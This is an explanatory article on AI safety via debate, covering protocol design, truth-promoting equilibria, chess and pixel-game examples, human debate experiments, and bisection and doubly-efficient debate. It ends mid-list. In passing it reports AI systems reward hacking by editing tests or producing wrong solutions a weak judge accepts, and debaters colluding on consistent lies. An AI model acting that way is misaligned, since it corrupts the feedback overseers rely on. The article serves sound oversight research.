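# AI debate protocols that end in a checkable claim

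## What a debate protocol is and what it is meant to achieve

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the winner earns a reward. The debaters narrow their disagreement from the whole answer to one part of it, then to one part of that part, until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. The judge checks this claim, called the leaf claim, and names the winner.

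A debate protocol is the set of rules that set out what a debater may say at each point, who speaks when, when the debate ends and how the judge decides who won. If the rules are poorly designed, a debater with a wrong answer can win by steering the argument towards a leaf claim (the final claim, which the judge can check) that happens to be true.

### Answers that nobody can check

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good answers, so someone or something has to judge which answers are good. A program can check a sum or a piece of code with automatic tests, but people judge many other kinds of answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well.

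*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a limit on human scoring. An AI system can learn some tasks by imitating a person who performs them. A person can judge other tasks without being able to perform them. For example, anyone can see whether a simulated robot has landed a backflip, though hardly anyone could steer it through one. But some answers are too long, or have flaws too subtle, for a person to judge. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but the person may not be able to tell whether it is real, and the objection may have a flaw of its own.

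*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes dozens of decisions for which several choices are defensible. It must also respect unwritten requirements, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then picking the most surprising one to analyse. Even an expert would find the finished work very hard to judge. Mistaken rewards also do harm beyond the task. In badly configured training for software engineering, AI systems have learned to edit the tests so that their code always passes, and Li and colleagues note that in some cases the dishonesty spread to settings unrelated to code. Scalable oversight is the general problem of giving accurate feedback to systems that can do more than their supervisors can check.

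### The 2018 proposal

The debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides who won, for instance by asking who said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

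"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and then changed their mind after the next. The debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

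This differs from a school debate or a trial in two ways. First, nobody assigns the debaters a side, so both may defend the true answer and, according to Irving and colleagues, no one has to lie. Second, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. A competitive debater loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered, but here a debater should attack the weakest one. A debater who changes the subject loses. If Alice had answered Bob's suggestion of Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was a good enough reply to her suggestion of Alaska.

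The proposal depends on the central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, Irving and colleagues hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that ordinary training methods can find this strategy, and that the resulting systems are about as capable as systems trained without safety measures. They treat this as an empirical claim that may be true for some questions and judges and false for others. For example, a judge who already believes the lie may not listen to the refutation.

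### Why one line of argument can be enough

A full case for either place in the holiday debate would be a tree containing every argument, every reply to each argument, and every reply to those replies. The debate follows a single path down that tree, so the judge never hears that Bali has nicer beaches or that Alaska is pleasant in summer.

A debate of six statements, with ten sensible options for each, can go a million ways, and the judge reads only one of them. That one can still be informative, because the debaters chose its path and each was trying to win. If Alice's answer is right, she has a sound reply to whatever Bob says. If her answer is wrong and the central claim holds, Bob has at least one line of attack that defeats her, and he will take it because he gains only by winning. So when Bob loses, the judge can infer that the attacks he did not try were no better.

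Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The best first move depends on a vast number of possible games. An amateur watching two professionals play one of them cannot follow the reasons for their moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

All of this depends on Bob being a good debater. If he overlooks the fatal objection, the judge learns nothing from his defeat. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to lie in ways he cannot refute, so Irving and colleagues suggest self-play, where one model plays both sides and the debaters are equally skilled. In the idealised setting of complexity theory, where the debaters play perfectly, a single path is enough to settle a very large class of problems. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that the judge in this setting needs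 to inspect only a tiny part of the transcript.

### The parts of a protocol

The five steps leave most of the rules unspecified. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) defines a debate game precisely, which makes it possible to ask what each rule does. In one of the paper's examples, a vegetarian diner must choose between a Thai and an Italian restaurant.

Kovařík and Carey use the term "environment" for the things that the designer of the debate cannot change. The environment includes a set of possible worlds, each with a probability. In one world the Italian restaurant serves nine vegetarian main dishes, and in another it serves only one. The environment also includes a measure of error, written τ (tau), which gives the distance between an answer and the truth in a given world. Here τ can stand for how disappointed the diner would be, say 0 at the Thai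 restaurant and 0.3 at the Italian one. Finally, it includes experiments, which are the checks the judge can make, such as looking at a menu. An experiment rules out the worlds that do not fit its result, but it does not reveal the whole world.

The designer controls the rest.

| Part | What it fixes | In the restaurant debate |
|---|---|---|
| Legal answers | The answers that a debater may defend | "Thai" or "Italian" |
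| Communication language | Everything a debater could possibly utter | English sentences of up to twenty words |
| Argumentation protocol | Which utterances are legal next, given the question, both answers and all arguments so far | Dispute the opponent's last claim, or support your own with a more specific one; no repetition |
| Termination condition | Which dialogues count as finished | Six arguments, or fewer if the debaters come to disagree about the contents of a menu |
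| Experiment-selection policy | Which single check the judge makes after a given dialogue | Open the menu in dispute and count |
| Debating incentives | Each debater's payoff, between −1 and 1, given the dialogue and the result of the check | +1 for the debater whose claim matches the menu, −1 for the other |

Both debaters know the facts, but the judge does not. The debaters choose their answers simultaneously. Debater 1 says Thai and debater 2 says Italian. Debater 1 argues that a vegetarian will find more to eat at the Thai restaurant, and debater 2 denies it. Debater 1 then makes a more specific claim, that the Italian menu has only one main dish without meat or fish. Debater 2 says there are nine. The judge can settle this disagreement by reading the menu, so the debate stops. The judge checks the menu and finds one such dish. Debater 1 receives +1 and debater 2 receives −1. The winner's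 answer, Thai, becomes the outcome of the debate, and its error is 0.

This exchange illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. Decomposition is splitting a claim into sub-claims that settle it, as when "Thai is the better choice" is split into claims about what each restaurant offers a vegetarian. Recursion is continuing the debate on one sub-claim as if it were the original question. Depth is the number of such steps. Here it is two, because the debate moves from the better restaurant to the choice of dishes, and then to the number on the Italian menu. The claim about that number is the leaf claim.

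The verdict in this example can also be wrong even when the leaf claim is true and the judge counts correctly. This would happen if the one vegetarian dish at the Italian restaurant were the diner's favourite food. Debater 2 could foresee this problem but could not raise it, because the argumentation protocol only let debaters deny the last claim or add detail about an earlier one. A better rule would also let a debater object that a claim, even if true, does not support the claim above it.

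A computer can enforce only some of these rules. It can block a debater from repeating a sentence word for word, but as Kovařík and Carey point out, only a judge can tell that a debater has made an old point in new words. Their definition also simplifies by assuming that the debaters know everything about the world. This is doubtful in the restaurant case, since they may have only a rough idea of what the diner likes.

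The debaters' payoffs must add up to zero because, as Irving and colleagues warn, two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a pair of lies that sound consistent. Kovařík and Carey describe this bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". A protocol cannot instead reward both debaters when both behave honestly, because nobody has a definition of honesty that could go into the reward.

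### When a protocol promotes the truth

A debate protocol should lead to the right answer when both debaters play as well as possible. Kovařík and Carey make this precise using an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Working backwards from the argument shows which answer each debater should choose. In the restaurant debate, if the debaters name different restaurants and both argue perfectly, the advocate of the Thai restaurant wins and gets +1, while the advocate of the Italian one gets −1. If both name the same restaurant, each has an expected score of 0, provided that chance decides who speaks first. Choosing "Thai" therefore gives a debater an expected score one point higher than choosing "Italian", whatever the opponent says: 0 instead of −1 if the opponent says Thai, and +1 instead of 0 if the opponent says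 Italian. So both debaters say Thai. With perfect players the argument may never take place, because knowing how it would go keeps them honest.

The same arithmetic can just as easily lead both debaters to the wrong answer. If the rules or the judge's habits let the Italian side win the argument, the signs flip and both debaters recommend the Italian restaurant. Their agreement is then no evidence that it is the better choice.

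A debate is *truth-promoting* if, in every possible world, every equilibrium leads only to outcomes with error 0. It is ε-truth-promoting, for a tolerance ε (epsilon), if the error never exceeds ε. If the protocol sends the diner to the Italian restaurant in the world described above, it cannot be truth-promoting, but it may be 0.3-truth-promoting. A weaker version limits only the average error. A protocol that gives a perfect answer in 99 of 100 equally likely worlds and an answer with error 1 in the last has an average error of 0.01 but a worst-case error of 1. Which measure matters depends on the consequences of a wrong answer.

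Work from complexity theory uses a different pair of terms, completeness and soundness. In this setting, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Li and colleagues define completeness to mean that if the claim is true, Alice can always win by arguing honestly and correctly, no matter what Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is false, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the protocol honestly, no matter what Alice does. A protocol needs both, because a judge who always sided with Alice would give perfect completeness but no soundness.

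The phrase "no matter what" sets a stronger requirement than equilibrium. In an equilibrium, honesty may be the best strategy only as long as the opponent also plays its equilibrium strategy. A strategy that is best against every opponent is dominant, and Li and colleagues argue that training towards dominant strategies is much more stable in practice. These theorems model the judge as a human-judgement oracle, which takes one small question at a time and returns the human's yes-or-no answer. The theorist counts how often a protocol has to query the oracle, and assumes that the human answers correctly.

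### Training a model and checking an answer

The 2018 proposal was to use debate for training, with the debates and the resulting rewards shaping the model. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, it is enough to stop after step 2, when the model has answered the user's question. No debate is needed at that point, although people often picture debate as something to run whenever an important question comes up.

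*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the first debater's payoff as the probability that the judge accepts a claim, and the second's as one minus that probability. In a working protocol, the debater with the correct side can secure the larger expected payoff within a set limit on computing time, whatever the opponent does. Training debaters to win should therefore favour correct answers.

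*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what a developer would have to show before relying on debate: that honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium for debaters with realistic computing power, that training comes close to that equilibrium, and that human judges are reliable enough on the small questions that reach them. Training may not come close if a model avoids arguments that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind.

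*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about training. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model presented a solution to the judge. It soon learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The gain over the baseline was small, but accuracy did not collapse after the peak. This is more useful than the gain itself, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when to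 stop training. The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques to get this result, because the critic had been winning almost every debate by writing more.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds that slight noise in the judge's feedback can disproportionately harm learning through debate, and that having the debaters compete can work less well than letting them cooperate. But cooperation would bring back the worry about collusion.

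Debate can also check a single answer without any training, and most experiments have studied this use because it takes fewer resources. They usually compare debate with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. In consultancy, one expert argues for one answer, and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is meant to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates a single system that may be misleading them. A real model would probably be right more than half the time, so better results than consultancy do not prove that debate is better than ordinary practice.

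Michael and colleagues used questions about short stories that the judges had not read. With human debaters, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two formats when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

A newer experiment used much stronger debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while accuracy in the consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is real, but the debate group started lower and ended only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9%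 to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance.

These results contrast with those of Kenton and colleagues, whose judge was also a weaker AI model but clearly benefited. One likely reason is that Carro and colleagues used debaters with no training in debate and assigned each of them a side. In the mathematics experiment, the benefit emerged during training, as the unassisted judge became easier to fool.

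## Formal and informal protocols: a chess match, a pixel game and a free conversation

A computer could enforce some of the rules in the restaurant debate, but others needed a judge. In a fully formal protocol, such as a board game, a program can decide whether a statement is legal, whether the debate is over and who won. In a fully informal one, such as an open conversation, the debaters write whatever they like and the judge has to decide all of this by reading. Many protocols fall between these two.

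### A chess game as a debate

Kovařík and Carey observe that a match of Go is already a debate, in which each move amounts to the argument "my strategy is the better one". Irving and colleagues suggest using such a match to check a recommended move. One copy of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go and chess, makes the move, a second copy plays the best reply it finds, and they continue until a novice can count the score.

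Suppose Alice claims that White can force a win from a certain chess position, and Bob denies it. They play on from that position, with Alice as White and Bob as Black. Alice wins the debate if she checkmates Bob, and Bob wins if the game ends in any other way, including a draw. The rules of chess fix which moves are legal, so neither debater can change the subject.

Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on a8, and it is White's turn. Alice moves her queen along the row to b7. The queen attacks the black king, the white king protects the queen, and the black king has no safe square. This is checkmate, and anyone who knows how the pieces move can confirm it. The leaf claim, "this is checkmate", settles the original claim that White could force a win.

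Most positions take longer. White can force a win if White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another such move, and so on until checkmate. A single game tests only one sequence of replies, so what it proves depends on how well the loser played, not the winner. If Bob defended perfectly and Alice still checkmated him, White could force a win from the start, because otherwise a perfect defence would have held. If Alice attacked perfectly and did not win, her claim was false.

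Now suppose that, in the position above, Alice mistakenly stops her queen one square short, on c7. The black king is not under attack but has no legal move, so the game is a draw by stalemate and Bob wins the debate. This verdict is wrong because Alice's original claim was true, even though the game was legal and the judge correctly recognised the stalemate.

More games between equally skilled players would not necessarily correct such errors. King, rook and bishop against king and rook is generally a draw if the weaker side defends correctly, but the defence is so difficult that the stronger side usually wins in practice. The grandmaster Keith Arkell has reportedly won this ending 27 times out of 27. A judge who relied on those results would conclude that the stronger side can force a win, which is usually false. The same problem can arise in self-play, because one debater may have a harder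 task even when both have the same ability.

The rules for ending the game also affect what the result proves. *Article 5* of the international chess federation's (FIDE) laws ends the game at once with stalemate, or when neither side could deliver checkmate by any series of legal moves. A player can also resign. *Article 9* lets a player claim a draw when the same position is about to appear for at least the third time. The fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

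These rules stop a losing player from dragging the game out forever, but the fifty-move rule can turn a win into a draw. Some positions with a rook and bishop against a rook are winnable but need up to 59 moves, so the defender can claim a draw first. Alice would then lose a debate about a position that White could have won with more moves. She therefore has to claim that White can force a win under the fifty-move rule.

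Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater argue that a question would take too long to settle. Suppose a debate about a game is limited to 100 moves. Alice says that this is not enough to decide the position, and then tries to delay her defeat while Bob tries to win quickly. Again assuming that both play well, Alice is wrong if Bob wins within 100 moves and right if he does not.

A debate could also end as soon as seven pieces remain, with the judge looking up the result in an endgame tablebase. This is a database that lists the result of every position with up to seven pieces (the current limit), including the kings, assuming perfect play. Programs build it by working backwards from checkmate. Ending the debate there avoids any mistakes the debaters would have made in the last phase, but doesn't correct earlier ones.

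### The pixel game

The experiment in the 2018 debate proposal was almost as formal as chess. Language models were then too weak to hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits from a standard collection called MNIST. The debaters saw the whole image and the judge did not. Knowing more than the judge stood in for being more intelligent than the judge. The main version had four rules:

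1. Each debater names a digit. The experimenters require one debater to name the true digit and the other to name a false one.
2. The debaters take turns revealing one pixel of the image, which must be part of the pen stroke and not the black background.
3. The game stops after four pixels in one version and six in another.
4. The judge gives each of the two named digits a score, based on the revealed pixels, and the higher score wins.

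The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained beforehand to recognise digits from four or six stroke pixels picked at random. The debaters were untrained and relied on a search program, which chose each pixel by trying 10,000 continuations and checking how the judge would respond.

Debaters could not lie about a pixel, but a dishonest debater could choose pixels that gave a false impression. In one example, the digit is a 5, but Alice says it is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve that make it look like one. Bob replies with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s are blank, and the judge correctly chooses 5.

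Irving and colleagues also tried a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. The judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose wrong.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar does not commit to a digit | Debate, both digits named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The third column is the fairer comparison with the judge alone, because in both cases the judge chooses among ten digits. Debate added 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six. The larger gains in the last column come partly from ruling out eight of the ten digits before the first pixel. Irving and colleagues partly offset this by playing a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counting the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. Even so, the liar did much worse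 when it had to commit to one digit.

Irving and colleagues suggest this result occurs because an image is likely to contain more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that support a lie. That depends on which pixels the rules allow debaters to reveal. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, the judge was easily persuaded that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. The likely reason is that debaters were not allowed to reveal background pixels, so an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

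Irving and colleagues also built a website for a less formal game, in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything to the judge, true or false, and draw rectangles to point at parts of the image. Each could reveal one pixel per debate, which the website guaranteed was genuine.

Suppose Alice truthfully says that a spot in the image is the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass with a dog behind it. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle she has drawn. They continue until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals that pixel. Each debater needs only one pixel, because revealing it disproves a false claim about its colour. If Bob does not use his pixel, he in effect admits that Alice's claim is true. In informal play at OpenAI, the honest side tended to win.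 The players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because inventing a detailed lie is hard.

### Free conversation

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates with no verified pixel and few rules. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how people stood in for AI debaters and exchanged messages of up to 350 characters. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. After trying several kinds of question, the team settled on short physics puzzles that needed little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. When it melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same?

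The team first planned to show the debates to paid online workers and compare their accuracy with that of guesses made before reading anything and answers given after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, so the team brought in capable, motivated judges. These judges could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

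Dishonest debaters could avoid defeat by ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them or complaining that they were too vague to answer. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest side asked what it meant for the density to vary, then added a new question. The judge had trouble remembering which objections still needed an answer. Both debaters often repeated their most persuasive points instead of narrowing the disagreement.

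A chess player in check must deal with the threat on the next move and cannot ask what "check" means instead. The free-text debates had no such rule, so the honest debater could find the flaw in the other side's argument but could not make it decide the debate.

Dishonest debaters also took control of how to approach the problem. They would break it down in the wrong way and then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer, so checking any one claim would not have helped. According to Barnes and colleagues, honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they presented their own.

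Barnes and colleagues had stopped making statistical comparisons by then, so these findings rest on their experience of running the debates. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, because a small statistical advantage would not show that honesty is systematically the better strategy. They replaced free text with structured rules that make the debaters choose one claim and spend the next round on it. Michael and colleagues later got better results with written debates between people, but their debaters could support a point with a verified quotation from the story.

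AI models can now write debate speeches, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether these debates help a weaker model judge a stronger one. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, on code and logic problems, an opening speech from the critic helped as much as a full debate with rebuttals. In chess, however, the replies show whether the first move was good.

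### Informal arguments about a formal game

In November 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong combined a formal game with free conversation. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which a weak player, Alex, played a chess program with advice from three stronger players. One adviser wanted him to win and the other two secretly wanted him to lose. They argued about his moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours, with no rules for the advice.

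Alex won, but he had not worked out whom to trust. He thought there was a 70% chance that one of the deceptive advisers was the honest one. He had tried to judge the moves rather than the advisers, and found this easier than thinking of good moves himself. The deceptive advisers gave mostly good advice at first to earn his trust, which also helped him, and the program played so badly that the game ended before one of them could do serious damage.

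On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an aggressive queen move. A deceptive adviser invented the objection that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played something safer. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the deceptive adviser had accidentally steered Alex away from a bad move that Zane had sincerely recommended. Alex had no way of telling this from the conversation. Later in the game, Alex rejected a good move from Zane because it involved a suspicious-looking sacrifice.

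The second game went worse. The player was new to chess and his advisers were much stronger. They could rarely discuss more than one or two moves ahead with him, so they argued from general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions. With time running out, a deceptive adviser urged the player to capture a rook. The honest adviser called this a terrible blunder, but the player took the rook, lost his queen and was soon in a hopeless position. Zane never organised a third game, and two games are too few to establish how often deception works.

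In a related exercise that gave readers more time, *AI debate* presented two chess positions, each with two imaginary AI advisers recommending different moves. In the first, the honest adviser backed its move with a long sequence of further moves. One reader initially preferred that move but could not follow the sequence, became suspicious and chose the other adviser's move.

In the second position, readers could question the advisers. The same reader asked several careful questions, concluded with 75% confidence that the deceptive adviser was the honest one, and played a move that turned a winning position into a losing one. He had not thought to ask about the reply that refuted the move. The advisers could only answer the reader's questions and could not respond to each other, so the honest adviser had no chance to point it out.

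### What a machine can enforce

A program can block repeated sentences, accept only "yes" or "no" as an answer, restrict the debaters to binary code, or end the debate after a fixed number of rounds. Kovařík and Carey leave it to the judge to spot reworded points and to apply any rule that the debate ends when nobody has anything relevant left to say.

The automatic rules take little effort to apply, and the debaters know in advance how they will work. But they can be both too weak and too strict. A ban on repeated sentences would not have stopped the dishonest debaters of 2019 from rewording their best point, and it could have stopped an honest debater from asking an ignored question again. Chess avoids this difficulty because its repetition rule applies to positions, and a program can recognise the same position even when different moves led to it. In ordinary English, someone has to decide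 whether two sentences make the same point. A language model could do this, but it would then be acting as a judge, and a debater could try to mislead it.

A fixed number of rounds has a similar drawback. It guarantees that the debate ends, but a losing debater can stall, as the dishonest side did in the ice debate. A judge who can end the debate when the arguments run out does not have to cut off a good reply. But the judge must then know the subject well enough to tell what is relevant, and debate is meant for questions that the judge does not understand well. Applying the rules also takes attention that the judge needs for the arguments.

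Even in chess, a person has to make some decisions. FIDE (2022) acknowledges that its laws cannot cover every situation, and recommends settling the remaining cases by comparing them with similar ones. In an informal debate, such decisions can determine the result. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating the judge as part of the rules and not as a player, because the judge may determine which arguments are legal, when the debate ends and who gets the reward. Two judges who disagree about what counts as a repeated point are therefore running different games, and one may be truth-promoting while the other is not.

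## Halving a dispute until one step is left

When two debaters disagree about the output of a computation, meaning a process that follows a fixed rule at every step, a formal protocol can make the honest debater's task much easier. One debater states what the computation had produced by its midpoint, and the other picks the half that must contain the error. They repeat this on that half until only one step is left, and the judge checks that step. Computer scientists call this method bisection.

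### An eight-step example

Suppose the rule is to double a number and keep only the last two digits. Starting from 3, eight steps give 6, 12, 24, 48, 96, 92 (because 96 doubled is 192), 84 and 68. Alice claims the final number is 70, and Bob disputes this. The judge is willing to do one doubling but not eight.

Asked for the number after step four, Alice says 48. This is right, so the error must come later and Bob picks the second half. Asked for the number after step six, she says 92, which is also right, and Bob again picks the second half. Two steps remain, and Alice must say which number came between 92 and 70. If she says 84, the last step is wrong, because 84 doubled ends in 68. If she says 85, the last step is correct, but the one before it is wrong, because 92 doubled ends in 84. Bob picks whichever step is wrong, and the judge needs to do only one doubling to confirm the error.

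Alice would also have lost if she had given a false number after step four. Bob would have picked the first half, which starts from the agreed number 3 and ends with a number that doubling 3 four times does not produce.

### A million steps in 20 rounds

A dispute over a computation of 1,048,576 steps takes 20 rounds to narrow to one step, because halving that number 20 times gives 1. Suppose Alice runs a program correctly up to step 700,000, gets the next step wrong and continues from the wrong result. Bob runs the same program without mistakes.

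| Round | Alice states the result after step | Is it right? | Half that Bob picks | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Yes | Second | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | No | First | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Yes | Second | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | No | First | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 700,001 | No | First | 1 |

Bob can always choose a half that contains an error. The disputed stretch starts with a correct result and ends with a wrong one. If Alice's midpoint is correct, Bob chooses the second half, and if it is wrong, he chooses the first. Either way, the new stretch also starts with a correct result and ends with a wrong one. After 20 rounds, the stretch is a single step from a correct result to a wrong one, and the judge can see that this step breaks the rule.

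Now suppose Alice's answer is correct and Bob challenges it anyway. She gives the true midpoint every time, so both halves are correct and Bob can't pick one that contains an error. After 20 rounds he is left disputing a correct step, and he loses when the judge checks it.

The judge only has to read the 20 midpoints, confirm that each is a possible state of the program, and check one step. They do not need to know whether any midpoint is right. Doubling the length of the computation adds one round, so a billion steps take about 30 rounds.

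Both debaters must accept the same program and starting point for the method to work. Each midpoint must also include everything later steps could depend on, such as the full contents of the computer's memory. If Alice could leave something out, she could later fill the gap with whatever value suited her.

An honest debater can still lose by mistake. If Bob had picked the first half in round 1, every remaining claim would have been true, and Alice would have won with a wrong answer. He can avoid this just by running the program and comparing his results with hers, which is much easier than defending a difficult chess ending.

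### From counting primes to PSPACE

Halving also works for some questions that don't involve a long chain of steps. Irving and colleagues use it to count prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. She has to say how many are in each half, and the two counts must add up to 26. She says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Bob knows that the second count should be 10, so he picks that half, and Alice splits it again. They eventually reach a single number that Alice has wrongly counted as prime, such as 91. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then notice at the end that 91 is 7 times 13.

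The general result in the 2018 paper is that a judge working in polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Polynomial time means the judge's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes.

Whether a judge can check a computation by bisection depends on how much memory it uses and hardly at all on how long it runs. The judge has to read the computer's state at each midpoint, so that state must be reasonably short. A computer whose complete state fits into 1,000 bits has only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. If it returns to an earlier state, it is in a loop and will never finish. Any computation that finishes therefore takes fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, and 1,000 rounds of halving are enough to check it.

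Irving and colleagues prove the result by adding turns to a debate. A judge working alone can answer problems in the class P. If Alice can propose a solution for the judge to check, such as a completed sudoku, the judge can answer problems in NP. A reply from Bob extends this to harder problems, and so does each further turn. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate covers all of PSPACE. Alice's claim is true if she has a good answer to whatever Bob says, as with a forced win in chess. Bisection has the same structure, because Alice needs a midpoint that she can defend whichever half Bob picks.

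The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In a computation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, an honest Alice would have to know the state halfway through, which no real machine could compute by running the program. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows that, in principle, the judge's limited ability need not limit the debaters.

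With real debaters, the assumption can hide an advantage for the dishonest side, which may be able to produce a false argument quickly even when the honest side would need an impossibly long time to find the flaw. The 2018 version of bisection also works only if every step has a single correct result, which is rarely true of steps that depend on human judgement.

### Limiting the honest side's work

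Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind addressed both problems in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They required that an honest debater be able to win with not much more work than solving the problem directly, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the judge do very little work. "Doubly" refers to these two limits.

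Bisection meets both requirements if the computation is short enough to run. An honest Alice runs the program once, keeps a record and reads the midpoints from it. An honest Bob compares her midpoints with his own record. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because she still has to include a false step somewhere.

If the program takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T. The judge's work grows with the size of the program's memory times log T, which is about 20 in base 2 for the million-step program.

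In return, the protocol covers fewer problems. The honest debater must be able to write out the whole argument in a reasonable time, and a person with enough patience must be able to check every step. This excludes the computation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Li and colleagues also say doubly-efficient debate solves a narrower class of problems than the 2018 protocol.

### Asking a person at one step

Any step of the program can be a question to the human-judgement oracle, which represents a person in the theory. For example, a program for checking a contract could include the step "Is this clause ambiguous?" *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* opens with the example of contracts and laws because a single misplaced comma in one can cost millions of dollars. Paying experts to read the whole of every contract a model drafts in training would be far too expensive. With debate, they would read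 only a few passages of each contract, however long it was.

The debaters have to run the whole program, so they use what they learned in training to predict how a person would answer every question. Only the judge's questions go to real people. If checking a contract involves 10,000 judgements, the debaters predict all 10,000, and people answer only the one in dispute. The method assumes that the debaters predict human judgement very accurately. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether it would work with less accurate predictions.

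Complexity theory also has ways for a weak judge to check the work of a single powerful system without an opponent. But these methods need a precise mathematical definition of the task, and some of the main theorems behind them become false when the program can consult an oracle. With two competing debaters, the judge does not need to know how the oracle works, because Bob finds the disputed question and the judge puts it to the oracle.

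With cross-examination, in which independent copies of a debater answer questions, the debate takes one round instead of 20. Alice writes out her complete record, and Bob points to the faulty step. The judge reads only the parts of the record that this step depends on.

### When people disagree

If three-quarters of readers think that a study is flawed and the rest do not, "Is this study flawed?" has no single correct answer. Two honest debaters could run the same program and end up with different records. The main protocol in the 2023 paper therefore has them argue about probabilities:

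1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the result is yes. At a question for the oracle, this is how likely a person is to say yes.
2. Each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole number from the sum. If what remains is no larger than Alice's probability, the debate continues as if the result were yes, and otherwise as if it were no.
3. Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
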